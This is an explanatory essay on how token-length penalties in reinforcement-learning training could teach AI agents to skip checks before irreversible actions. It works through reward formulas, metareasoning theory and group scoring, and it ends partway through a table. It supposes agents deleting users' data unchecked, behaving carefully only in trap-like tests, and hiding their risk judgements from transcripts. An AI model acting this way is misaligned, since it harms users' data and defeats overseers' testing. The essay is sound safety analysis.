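# Length penalties and the risk that agents learn to treat high-stakes steps as routine

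## Length penalties, difficulty and stakes

A length penalty is any part of a training reward that falls as a language model produces more text. Developers apply length penalties to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, because the working costs money and takes time. Many of these models now also run as agents that read files, run commands, send messages and change records, often with nobody reviewing each action. An agent rewarded for writing less may learn to skip the thinking that would have caught a serious mistake, because its reward falls with the length of its output but seldom with the harm it causes. No published experiment appears to test that whole claim directly, so the arguments for and against it rest on indirect evidence.

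### How reinforcement learning trains a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities, and training changes the weights.

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights by trial and error. The Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a typical version. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt is called a rollout. A checker gives a rollout 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and adjusts the weights to make above-average rollouts more probable. If the model gets a problem right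 in two attempts out of eight, the average is 0.25, so each right rollout counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. Training that scores rollouts against others on the same task is called group-relative, and its most common variant is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Because the checker scores only the final answer, the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of a rollout's useful and useless lines together.

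A model's reasoning tends to get longer when the reward depends only on whether its final answer is correct. The Kimi Team saw response length rise significantly during training, along with performance. Such a reward does nothing to discourage length. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer gets the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000.

Training an agent works the same way, but on a longer unit called a trajectory. *WebSeer* (2025), a paper on a web-search agent, defines a trajectory as a sequence of steps, each with an observation (what the agent sees), an action (what the model writes, including any call to a tool) and a reward. An agent asked to free disk space might list the folders, read their sizes, look inside one and delete it. Before any of these actions it may deliberate, which here means writing reasoning text that can include a check of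 what the action would do.

Long reasoning is expensive to generate. According to Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, computation grows with the square of the reasoning's length and memory grows in proportion to it, so a company that matches a competitor's offer may serve its model at a loss. A code sample in Analytics Vidhya's *7 Kimi K3 Features That Make Every Other Model Feel Outdated* prices that model's output at $15 per million tokens. At that rate, 2,000 tokens of deliberation cost three cents. An agent that deliberates at that length before each of 200 steps spends $6 on one task, and at 100 tokens a second its user waits more than an hour for the thinking alone. Some of this is wasted on what Zhu and Li (2025), in their survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, call overthinking, which is long, redundant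 reasoning even on trivial questions.

### Four rules for pricing length

Suppose a model attempts one task four times, giving one right and one wrong answer at each of two lengths, 500 and 3,000 tokens. The table gives the reward for each attempt under four published kinds of rule, one of which has two variants. The settings are illustrative.

| Rule | Right, 500 | Right, 3,000 | Wrong, 500 | Wrong, 3,000 |
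|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 0.0001 per token | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Group-relative, weight 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Exact target of 1,000 tokens | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Maximum target of 1,000 tokens | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard cut-off at 2,000 tokens | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**A fixed price on correct answers.** With n for the number of tokens and p for the token price, the rule is:

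reward = 1 − p × n if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

A wrong answer scores 0 at any length. Cutting an already short right answer from 500 tokens to 100 still raises its reward from 0.95 to 0.99. Arora and Zanette train with a similar rule. They compare each answer's length with the average for correct answers to the same prompt, pass the result through an S-shaped curve, multiply it by a constant α, and subtract it from the reward for a right answer. With α at 0.2, a right answer one standard deviation shorter than average scores about 0.95, and one that is a standard deviation longer scores about 0.85. The curve keeps every right answer above every wrong one, which the fixed penalty fails to do once p × n exceeds 1. Comparing answers within a prompt keeps the rule from penalizing hard problems, which take longer reasoning, more heavily than easy ones.

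**The group-relative rule of Kimi k1.5.** The Kimi Team compare each rollout with the shortest and longest in its group:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest).

A right answer receives λ. A wrong answer receives λ only when λ is negative, and 0 otherwise, so it can be penalized for being long but gets no bonus for being short. The trainers multiply this value by a weight and add it to the ordinary reward of 1 or 0. With a weight of 0.2, the short right answer in the table gets 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1. Because λ is scaled to the range of lengths in each group, the difference in reward between the shortest and longest answers is the same whether the lengths run from 40 to 60 tokens or from 4,000 to 6,000. The pressure to shorten therefore does not fade as answers get shorter.

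*ERR+* (2026) also treats right and wrong answers differently, so that short but incorrect responses earn no bonus. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compares a length reward given to all answers with one given only to correct answers. Rewarding all answers led to lower accuracy and longer outputs. The paper's explanation is that the model comes to treat short wrong answers and long right ones as about equally rewarding.

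**The target length of L1.** Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, write a target into the prompt ("Think for 1,000 tokens") and charge for missing it in either direction:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − 0.0003 × |target − n|.

The rule also penalizes a wrong answer for missing the target. Of the four rules, only this one penalizes a right answer for being too short, so it can teach a model to think longer as readily as it can teach it to think less. Aggarwal and Welleck call the resulting model L1-Exact. They then train it further into L1-Max, which treats the target as a maximum. A right answer earns 0.5 + α × (target − n), held between 0 and 1, and a wrong one earns 0. The table uses α = 0.0003 here too. A right answer that lands on the target now earns only 0.5, and a shorter one earns more.

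**The hard cut-off of ThinkPrune.** Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, discard everything past a token limit before the checker looks for an answer:

reward = 1 if a right answer appears within the limit, and 0 otherwise.

Hou and colleagues set a token limit, and a correct answer that exceeds it by even one token scores the same as a wrong one. Length within the limit is not penalized, so there is no direct pressure to shorten an answer that is already short. But they also tighten the limit in rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 to 2,000, so each round leaves less room than the one before.

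### Length penalties in developers' training runs

Such rules are also used outside academic experiments on small models. Moonshot AI has described some form of length control in three successive reports. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), which came after the report with the group-relative rule, sets a maximum number of tokens per response for each type of task. The trainers cut off and penalise responses that exceed it. The report's stated reason is that, outside reasoning tasks, the benefits of longer responses often don't justify the extra tokens.

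*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that models trained under rigid budgets often failed to use extra tokens when later given them, and fell back on truncated reasoning even for complex problems. Its remedy, Toggle, alternates between phases with and without a budget. In the budget phase, it enforces the limit only on problems that the model already solves more often than a set threshold. In a test on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, Toggle cut output by 25 to 30% on average, with what the developers call a negligible effect on performance. They also found that "repeated verifications", which they class as redundant, became much rarer. That label is probably fair on a mathematics benchmark, but the benchmarks in that test do not show whether a second check is redundant before an agent overwrites a file.

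The Korean model described in *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) was trained with both L1 rewards, first for about 300 steps on the exact version to learn to control length, then for about 100 on the maximum version to shorten its reasoning where possible. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reducing the reward for correct answers in proportion to the number of hesitation words, such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". Near the end of training, mathematics rollouts contained 0.6 such words on average, against 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The count per thousand characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21, which suggests that the responses also became much shorter.

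Some agents are also trained with length penalties. WebSeer applies no penalty up to an expected length, then one that rises linearly to a maximum, and it separately discounts the reward each time the agent submits another answer. *FrogNano* (2026) lets its coding agent use N tokens over the whole trajectory without penalty. A successful trajectory whose total length n exceeds N earns 1 − α × ln(n ÷ N), so with α at 0.1, using twice the allowance reduces the reward to 0.93. Failed trajectories receive no length penalty. Because the count covers everything the agent writes, saving a hundred tokens just before a deletion has the same effect on the reward as saving a hundred before a directory listing.

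There is some direct evidence that length penalties change what an agent does as well as how much it writes. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes an agent that judges computer code. In a comparison run with a continuously applied penalty, the median response fell from 17,200 tokens to 12,900, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7, and the success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. The developers took the agent's reduced interaction with its environment as a sign that a constant penalty can limit exploration. They preferred a penalty that switches on and off, and that applies only to successful rollouts that are long for their group, on tasks where at least a quarter of the group shares the top score.

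Agents can also become very good at avoiding whatever a reward penalises. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a knowledge-work agent's task score rose 11 points during training, from 69.3% to 80.3%, while its score after penalties rose about 21 points, from 58.9% to 80.2%. Roughly half of the gain in the second score therefore came from avoiding penalties. These penalties were for faulty and repeated tool calls, so the result is only an analogy for length penalties.

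It is hard to say how far all this applies to the most widely used commercial systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published reward formulas of this kind for their leading models. Zhu and Li list Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet among released models with adaptive or hybrid reasoning, but a model can acquire that ability in several ways, so having it does not reveal which reward was used in training. It would be a little surprising if none of these companies penalized token use in training, since they face the same costs as Moonshot AI, but that is a guess. Even the open reports are incomplete. Where the Kimi reports set out their rules, they omit numbers that determine how strongly those rules affect training, such as the weight on the k1.5 length reward and the accuracy threshold in Toggle.

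### Difficulty is not stakes

Developers know that a crude length penalty can damage performance, so they design much of these rules to protect difficult problems. Difficulty here means how likely the model is to get something wrong without deliberation, which trainers can estimate easily. The Kimi Team had a model answer each problem ten times and treated a low pass rate as high difficulty. Toggle and the code-judging agent use success rates within the group to decide where to push for shorter responses, and ERR+ uses the group's average length to estimate difficulty.

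Stakes are how much is lost if a step goes wrong, including whether anyone can undo it. An agent's work contains every combination of the two:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | Listing the files in a folder | Deleting a folder that has no backup |
| **Difficult** | Solving a hard logic puzzle in a scratch file | Moving a hospital's live patient records to a new database format |

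The puzzle is harder than the deletion, but less is at stake. An agent might fail the puzzle half the time and lose only the attempt. It might pick the right folder to delete 99 times in 100, but the one mistake could destroy a year of someone's work. Judged by pass rate, the puzzle deserves more thought and the deletion is a good place to save tokens. In most training environments, both failures would also earn the same reward, 0 instead of 1, which is one reason a length penalty may end up penalising caution.

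Length itself is no better a guide. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), discussing the quality of a model's proposed search queries, notes that a short output may mean that the user's intent was obvious or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input. When an agent is about to delete a folder, a short deliberation may mean that it had already confirmed the contents in an earlier step or that it never checked them.

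Rules that relax length penalties for difficult work mostly judge difficulty over a whole problem or trajectory, whereas stakes belong to single steps. If an agent nearly always completes a routine clean-up job, these rules treat the whole job as easy, including the one command that nobody can reverse. FrogNano is a partial exception, apparently as a side effect. Its trainers drop groups of rollouts that all received the same raw reward, so a task that the agent solves every time exerts no length pressure.

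A penalty that spares difficult steps might also spare high-stakes ones. Dangerous steps are often difficult too, as with the hospital records, and a model may start training with a habit of care around deletions and payments that a modest length penalty doesn't remove. But pass rates and group lengths don't measure how much harm a mistake would do, so the protection would have to come from that overlap or that habit rather than from the penalty.

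## Why a price on tokens can teach an agent to treat risky steps as routine

Checking a risky step is worthwhile when the loss it prevents outweighs the effort of checking. A length penalty measures that effort exactly, since software can count every token, but the training reward includes the loss only to the extent that a developer's checker detects and scores it. If the reward captures a small fraction of the real loss, an agent can earn more by skipping checks that its users would want. An agent that maximises its reward will then skip them, even if nothing malfunctions.

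### The value of computation

The theory of when to stop thinking is older than language models. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces it to 1968, when Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good separately proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve the decision that follows. Good had chess programs in mind. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea in the late 1980s and early 1990s and used it to control a program that played Othello. Researchers now usually call the approach rational metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason.

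Its central quantity is the value of computation. In words, the formula is:

value of computation = expected value of the best action after thinking − expected value of the best action before thinking − cost of thinking.

An agent should keep thinking while some computation has positive value, and act when none does. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the aim as maximising the rewards of the resulting decisions minus the penalties for the computations.

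Under this formula, thinking has value only if it might change the action. If an agent would delete a folder whatever it found inside, looking inside has no value, however high the stakes. Irreversibility alone doesn't justify thinking either. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026), which models irreversible choices in biological and engineered systems, finds that delay is worthwhile when the alternatives are hard to tell apart and waiting sacrifices fairly little.

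For a step that might go wrong, the formula reduces to a simple test. The agent should deliberate if

(drop in the chance of a mistake) × (loss from a mistake) > cost of deliberating.

Difficulty affects the first factor, and the stakes are the second. Hay and colleagues prove a related limit on how much an ideal agent will think. On average, it performs no more computations than the value of perfect information (knowing in advance exactly how each action would turn out) divided by the penalty for each computation. If the agent's reward counts only a tenth of the loss, this limit also falls to a tenth.

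Hay and colleagues also show that an agent tends to stop too early if it judges each computation as though it were the last, because changing a decision often takes several computations. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) likewise separates the immediate value of a computation from the value of the later ones it makes possible. Listing a folder's contents, for instance, achieves little until the agent compares them with the user's request. Reinforcement learning on whole rollouts avoids this error in principle, because the reward arrives after the complete check. But an agent that tries out partial checks may find that they never raise its reward, since half a check still incurs half the token penalty and may bring no benefit.

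### A worked example: deleting a folder

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent is about to delete a folder that has no backup. If it does so without checking, there is a 2% chance that it deletes something its user needs. The agent can first reread the request and compare it with what it has seen of the folder, which takes 500 tokens and cuts that chance to 0.2%. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the check lowers the agent's reward by 0.05, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing the task.

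The check lowers the chance of a ruinous deletion by 1.8 percentage points, so its benefit is 0.018 times the loss. Suppose the true loss is 100, meaning the user would give up a hundred completed tasks to avoid it. The recorded loss, the part of the harm that the training reward counts, may be much smaller.

| Loss that the reward counts | Benefit of the check | Cost of the check | Net effect on reward |
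|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.05 | −0.032 |
| 2.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | about 0 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.05 | +0.13 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.05 | +1.75 |

At the true loss, the check prevents an expected loss 36 times as large as the length penalty it incurs. But most training environments count a ruined folder only as a failed task, which is a recorded loss of 1. An agent that maximises its reward then learns to skip the check, because checking raises its expected reward only when the recorded loss is above about 2.8. The result hardly changes if the penalty applies only to successful attempts, as in the fixed-price rule. The agent's expected reward is then 0.948 with the check and 0.98 without it.

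A harmful mistake can also leave the reward unchanged. If the task is to free disk space and the checker only measures free space, deleting the wrong folder earns full reward. Under a length penalty, checking the folder first, however briefly, would then only lower the agent's reward.

Hay and colleagues prove a ceiling on how many computations an ideal agent performs on average, and it gives a similar result. Perfect information would remove the whole 2% risk, so it is worth 0.02 times the loss. If each token counts as one computation, an ideal agent would write at most 20,000 tokens on average before this deletion when the loss is 100, and at most 200 when it is 1.

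Different numbers can reverse the result. With a recorded loss of 1, a check that gave the same protection in fewer than 180 tokens would still be worthwhile, so training should first shorten the check and only later eliminate it. If the penalty per token were a tenth as large, the full 500-token check would be worthwhile too. If the step were difficult and the check cut the chance of a mistake from 20% to 2%, the benefit would be 0.18 and the agent would keep checking. The steps most at risk are those the agent nearly always gets right without thinking, but where a rare mistake does harm that the reward doesn't include.

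### Objectives that price thinking without pricing harm

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) turns the value of computation into a training reward for language models. The reward for a stretch of reasoning is its utility minus a penalty for each token. Utility is the increase in the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer when it has the reasoning in context. Because the formula doesn't account for stakes, raising that probability from 98% to 99.8% adds 0.018 whether the model is answering a quiz question or deciding whether to delete something.

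That omission did no harm in their experiments, because they used school science, common sense, mathematics and logic questions, where one wrong answer matters about as much as another. The reward also worked well. A Llama model with 3 billion weights averaged 50.1% accuracy and 171 output tokens per question, compared with 47.4% and 223 tokens when its training examples were filtered by correctness alone. The gap in output length between hard and easy questions widened, so the model had learned something about where thinking helps. De Sabbata and colleagues counted a question as easy if the model could answer it without reasoning. By that standard most deletions are easy, and an agent trained this way would presumably think less about them.

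Objectives for agents can leave out harm in the same way. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) defines the ideal run as the one with the lowest combined total of time, tokens, tool calls and files read, among runs whose chance of success reaches a chosen target. If the target is 98%, the unchecked deletion in the example counts as ideal and the 500-token check counts as waste.

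Yin and Feng have a fair complaint, though, about a capable agent that spends several minutes on a two-line edit to a website it has already edited many times, rereading files and reconfirming dependencies. They propose that the agent estimate what a task needs, try the smallest plan that could work, and widen its search only if verification fails. Over 121 simulated code edits, this matched the strongest alternative's 100% success while cutting cost by 85%. The method suits code edits because the agent can try again when an edit fails a test. If the agent deletes data that has no backup, verification can detect the mistake only after the data is lost.

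### Deliberation costs in reinforcement learning

Before anyone trained language models to reason at length, reinforcement learning researchers were already penalizing agents for deliberation. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) studied agents that play Atari games using options. An option is a routine of several actions, such as walking to a door, that runs until the agent ends it. Each time the agent ends one routine and chooses another, the researchers subtract a fixed amount from its reward.

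Harb and colleagues show algebraically that, with this penalty, the agent should change course only if the alternative is better by more than the penalty. They wanted this effect because following a routine is faster than choosing what to do. In the deletion example, an agent halfway through a clean-up routine would lose 0.05 by stopping to reconsider, and the recorded benefit of doing so is 0.018, so it carries on and deletes the folder.

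A fixed margin is the same size before a disastrous move as before a harmless one. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces it with a learned cost that varies with the agent's situation and its current routine. This cost could be lower before a dangerous step, but presumably only if the reward distinguishes dangerous steps from safe ones.

An agent can learn to use less computation when computation is penalized, without calculating what that computation is worth. *Sequential sampling without comparison to boundary through model-free reinforcement learning* (2024) simulates a learner that finds out by trial and error when to wait for more evidence and when to commit to a decision. When the penalty for waiting rises over the course of the simulation, the learner starts to decide more quickly. A language model trained with a length penalty could pick up the same tendency without representing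 how much each token is penalized.

### Effort moves to what the employer measures

Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is paying teachers by test scores. Critics argue that teachers paid this way will stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure, to spend more time on the basic skills the tests do measure. Incentive pay affects how workers divide their attention among their duties, as well as encouraging them to work.

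One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's results concerns a builder who renovates a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an hour spent on speed is an hour taken from detail, and that the job is worthless without some attention to detail. They prove that, within the kind of contract they study, the homeowner should pay a fixed wage with no bonus for speed. With any such bonus, the builder earns most by putting every hour into speed.

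A length penalty works like a bonus that builders get for speed. Trainers can measure saved tokens perfectly, but they can barely measure the harm that a check prevents, if at all. The comparison isn't exact, because builders have limited energy even without a bonus. An agent has no such limit apart from its maximum output length, so it would lose nothing by checking if there were no length penalty.

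The builder's all-or-nothing response also depends on the two kinds of work competing completely. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for bonuses improves when duties complement each other, so that effort on one makes the other easier. Checking a folder partly complements finishing the task, since an agent that reads the contents is more likely to delete the right thing. The ordinary reward for success therefore offsets part of the penalty for checking, 0.018 of the 0.05 in the worked example.

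Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a neglected duty either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. Similarly, a developer using a length penalty can count more of the harm in the agent's reward or lower the penalty per token.

### Rare harms and group scoring

The comparison so far has been between average rewards, but a training algorithm works from only a limited number of rollouts, usually in small groups. Three features of that process can put careful agents at a further disadvantage.

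**Most checks find nothing.** If eight rollouts all skip the check, there is an 85% chance that none of them deletes the wrong folder. If four check and four skip, there is a 92% chance that all eight succeed. When they do, their rewards differ only by the length penalty, so the four that skipped the check get the higher reward.

Over enough groups, rare failures would appear at their true rate, and an algorithm that used the raw rewards would weight them correctly, but a finite training run may include none. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 50, a thousand unchecked attempts would have a 90% chance of producing no disaster. The habit of skipping the check is also hard to reverse once formed. When all eight rollouts in a group skip the check and one goes wrong, training can make that rollout less probable, but the group contains no careful rollout to make more probable.

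**A short check can receive the full length penalty.** The group-relative rule of Kimi k1.5 scores each rollout by its position between the shortest and the longest in its group. Suppose seven successful rollouts have the same length and an eighth, also successful, adds a 300-token check. The seven receive the highest possible length score, +0.5, and the eighth receives the lowest, −0.5. With a weight of 0.2, their rewards are 1.1 and 0.9. The rollout with the check earns 0.2 less than the others, which is four times the penalty for the longer check in the worked example. A 30-token check would receive the same penalty. If the 300-token check gave the same protection as the longer one, the break-even recorded loss would rise from 2.8 to about 11.

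The rule penalizes extra tokens much less when lengths in the group vary more. If they already range from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, adding 300 tokens to a rollout in the middle lowers its reward by only 0.01, and the check raises expected reward even with a recorded loss of 1. Near-identical lengths are most likely on short, familiar jobs that the agent does the same way every time, and these jobs often include easy, high-stakes steps.

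**Some algorithms discard the size of the loss.** The standard version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. One very bad result increases the standard deviation, so the division cancels out how bad the result was. The table shows three groups of eight rollouts. In each group, seven rollouts skip the check and succeed, and one does something different.

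| What the eighth rollout does | Its score with the division | Its score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the wrong folder, recorded loss 1 | −2.65 | −0.875 |
| Deletes the wrong folder, recorded loss 100 | −2.65 | −87.5 |
| Runs the 0.05 check and succeeds | −2.65 | −0.044 |

With the division, running a check that turns out to be unnecessary scores exactly as badly as destroying the user's work. Lowering the token price would not help in such a group, because the division cancels the reduction too.

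Recording the full harm might not be enough either. Suppose the reward counts a loss of 100, and one rollout checks while the other seven skip. The careful rollout's score, averaged over all possible group outcomes, is about −2.2 with the division and about +1.5 without it. Training with the division would therefore discourage a check whose benefit is 36 times its length penalty.

Rewards in real groups usually vary for other reasons too. If that variation already gave a harmless group a standard deviation of 0.1, the careful rollout would score only about −0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation also favors caution in one respect, because it lowers the score of a lone failure with a recorded loss of 1 from −0.875 to −2.65. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight that GRPO gives to a small improvement on a problem with success rate p, which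 is 1 ÷ √(p(1 − p)) for large groups. The weight is about 7.1 at a success rate of 98%, compared with 2 at 50%. GRPO therefore puts strong pressure on removing rare failures, regardless of which ones are disastrous.

Several recipes omit the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified the division as a source of difficulty bias, in which the spread of a question's rewards changes how much that question counts in training. Its corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), uses the reward minus the group average. An older method, RLOO (reinforce leave-one-out), compares each rollout with the average of the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that RLOO's scores equal Dr. GRPO's multiplied by a constant, which is 8/7 for a group of eight. The method in Kimi k1.5 also subtracts the average without dividing. *What Broke & Why* (2026),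 a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses keep getting longer without becoming more accurate, or when updates seem to come mostly from the easiest prompts. None of this work is about high-stakes steps, so any protection for them is a side effect. A score of −87.5 could also destabilise training.

Mathematics experiments provide limited evidence that a length penalty can cut too much reasoning from easy problems. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model using GRPO with a simple penalty per token. On grade-school problems, its average output fell from 1,683 tokens to 421 and its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. On a harder benchmark, output fell from 4,662 tokens to 3,069 and accuracy only from 85.0% to 84.3%. A second model showed the same pattern on these two benchmarks. Peng and colleagues are mainly concerned that a fixed penalty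 suppresses necessary reasoning on hard problems, but both models lost the most accuracy on the easiest benchmark. Wrong answers to school problems don't show how the models would treat a dangerous command.

Developers would probably notice a fall of that size, and they would certainly notice the sudden collapses in accuracy that the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) attributes to some length penalties under GRPO. The loss of the check in the worked example would be much harder to notice, because it would lower the success rate on one kind of step from 99.8% to 98%, which would barely change an average over many kinds of task.

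### Three ways to end up skipping the check

All this predicts that the agent will skip the check, but not what happens inside the agent when it does. At least three things could be happening, and an observer who sees only that the check is gone can't tell which.

| What the agent does at the deletion | Its likely answer if someone asks whether the step is risky |
|---|---|
| Rates the step as low-stakes, and so skips the check | No |
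| Rates the step as high-stakes, and skips the check anyway | Yes |
| Never rates the step | Yes, once the question makes it consider the matter |

The idea that the agent comes to rate deletions as low-stakes has the least theoretical support. A length penalty rewards short successful rollouts, not false beliefs about deletion, and a model can still represent deletion as permanent while it learns to write less before deleting files. But training could plausibly lead to misjudgement in one way. An agent that writes "routine clean-up, safe to proceed" uses only a few tokens and succeeds 98 times in 100, so training may reinforce that sentence along with everything else in the rollout. The agent may then write it in cases where it isn't true. It is hard to say whether that would be a belief or just a habit of phrasing.

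The theory most strongly suggests that the agent never assesses the stakes of a step, at least in writing. A written assessment uses tokens like any other text, so the penalty discourages both the assessment and the check that might follow it. Similarly, in the model of Harb and colleagues, an agent in the middle of a routine carries on until the routine ends, without reconsidering each action.

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model. The agent can act on its environment or take a "thought action", which earns no reward and changes only the agent's internal state. Because rewards shrink with delay, each thought slightly lowers the value of later rewards. Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal agent never thinks, because it does better by going straight to the action that the thinking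 would have led to.

Thinking can still appear during training as a temporary support. In a ten-position toy example, the agent starts with one internal state in which it always moves away from the goal and another in which it always moves towards it. After one round of improvement, it has learned to think first, switching to the second state before it moves. After four rounds, it moves directly when it is near the goal and still thinks first when far away. After ten, it has learned the right moves and no longer thinks at all.

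A language model might stop writing out its deliberation on familiar steps in much the same way, with little harm if acting directly works just as well. But the proof assumes that the agent can eventually learn the best action for every situation. An agent about to delete a folder it has never seen before hasn't learned what to do with it, and checking first may be its only way to find out.

The theory also allows for an agent that rates the step correctly but still skips the check. The agent might represent the risk in its internal activity without writing about it, which would use no tokens and so incur no penalty. If the recorded loss is too small, the agent has no reason to act on that risk. Someone reading the transcript could not distinguish this agent from one that never considered the risk, because neither would have written about it.

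These differences affect both how to test an agent and how to fix it. A questionnaire about which actions are dangerous would catch an agent that misjudges deletions, but the other two would probably pass. A reminder to consider the stakes might be enough for an agent that never rates the step, but it would do little for one that already knows the risk and has learned that checking isn't worth the tokens.

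### Whether careful habits survive

The main reply to this argument is that an agent may already have learned, from human writing and earlier training, to pause before it deletes files or sends money. The penalty would have to remove that habit, and it might not.

The models above give only modest reason to expect an agent to keep habits that aren't rewarded. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for workers who take some pleasure in their work and put in some effort on a fixed wage. Their builder attends to detail on a fixed wage, but stops doing so entirely when the homeowner introduces a bonus for speed. In Hanna and Corrado's toy example, thinking emerges because of how the agent starts out, but continued training removes it.

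A firm habit is safer under group-relative training than these results suggest, because this training learns from differences between rollouts. If a model checks before 99 deletions in 100, only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts will include a skipped check. In the other groups, training can reward shorter checks but not skipped ones. Training also ends eventually, as it did for HyperCLOVA X THINK after about 100 steps of shortening. An agent with a strong habit might finish such a run with shorter checks but still make them, whereas one that already skipped half its checks would be at much greater risk of losing the rest.

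Agents are most likely to learn a habit of checking if training includes failures that the checker detects and scores. If a recorded failure lowers the reward by 1, a 500-token check raises the expected reward once it prevents a failure in more than 5% of attempts. Developers could therefore build training tasks in which an unchecked deletion often goes wrong. If the check cut the failure rate in those tasks from 20% to 2%, it would add 0.18 to the expected reward, while the length penalty would subtract 0.05. This would work even if the reward still treated a ruined folder as an ordinary failed task. The developers would not have to estimate the true harm, because making the mistake more common in training can substitute for penalizing it more heavily.

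Training on tasks full of traps works only if the agent carries the habit of checking over to real tasks, where mistakes are much rarer. If training mixes these tasks with ordinary ones, an agent that can tell them apart gets the most reward by checking only in the tasks with traps. It would then look careful in any test that resembled those tasks, but could still delete a user's folder without checking its contents.

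## Experiments on models trained to reason briefly

A length penalty on mathematics problems could change how an agent deletes folders only if the brevity carries over to other tasks. Researchers have tested whether it carries over by training small models on mathematics with a length penalty and then giving them other work. The models become briefer on that work too, usually with little loss of accuracy, but some also use cruder methods or follow their own rules less reliably.

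### Brevity carries over from mathematics

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared three length penalties on three open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo3-7B. They trained each model on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems, once under ThinkPrune's hard cut-off, once under L1's exact target and once under the group-relative rule of Kimi k1.5. They then ran the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

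The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, which has 500 mathematics problems, and on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. Token counts are averages and include only the reasoning.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | MMLU-Redux accuracy | MMLU-Redux tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 89% | 5,497 | 87% | 2,221 |
| ThinkPrune, limit 4,000 | 93% | 1,061 | 86% | 671 |
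| Group-relative | 90% | 893 | 85% | 490 |
| L1, target 3,000 | 87% | 2,474 | 84% | 2,032 |
| L1, target 1,000 | 75% | 752 | 81% | 608 |
| L1, target 512 | 69% | 436 | 79% | 399 |

The group-relative rule cut reasoning on general questions by 78%, though this training included no such questions, and accuracy fell by only two points. The ThinkPrune row is more surprising because that rule puts no direct pressure on answers within its limit of 4,000 tokens, and the original model averaged only 2,221 on the general questions. Training still cut that average by 70%. A rule that only penalises very long answers can therefore also shorten ordinary ones, and it may shorten an agent's brief check before a deletion even when that check is well within the limit.

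*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports the same kind of spread to other tasks. Its length penalty applied only to mathematics, but the models also wrote less on science questions, common-sense questions, programming and tasks with long inputs, with minimal loss of accuracy. According to the paper, this happens because the penalty reduces redundant self-verification and continued reasoning after the model has the right answer, both of which occur in reasoning on any subject.

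That explanation is encouraging for reducing costs but somewhat worrying for agents. Rechecking a sum often adds nothing because the model already has all the information, whereas an agent that looks inside a folder before deleting it may learn something new. A model that has learned from mathematics that checking rarely helps could apply that lesson to tasks where checking is useful. These experiments did not test whether models treat the two kinds of check alike.

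The closest test may be whether a model notices missing information. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that the accompanying text did not answer and counted how often each model said so. They compared models trained with the two L1 rules against the original models.

| Original model | Before training | After L1-Exact | After L1-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
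| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion weights | 51.0% | 34.6% | 36.6% |
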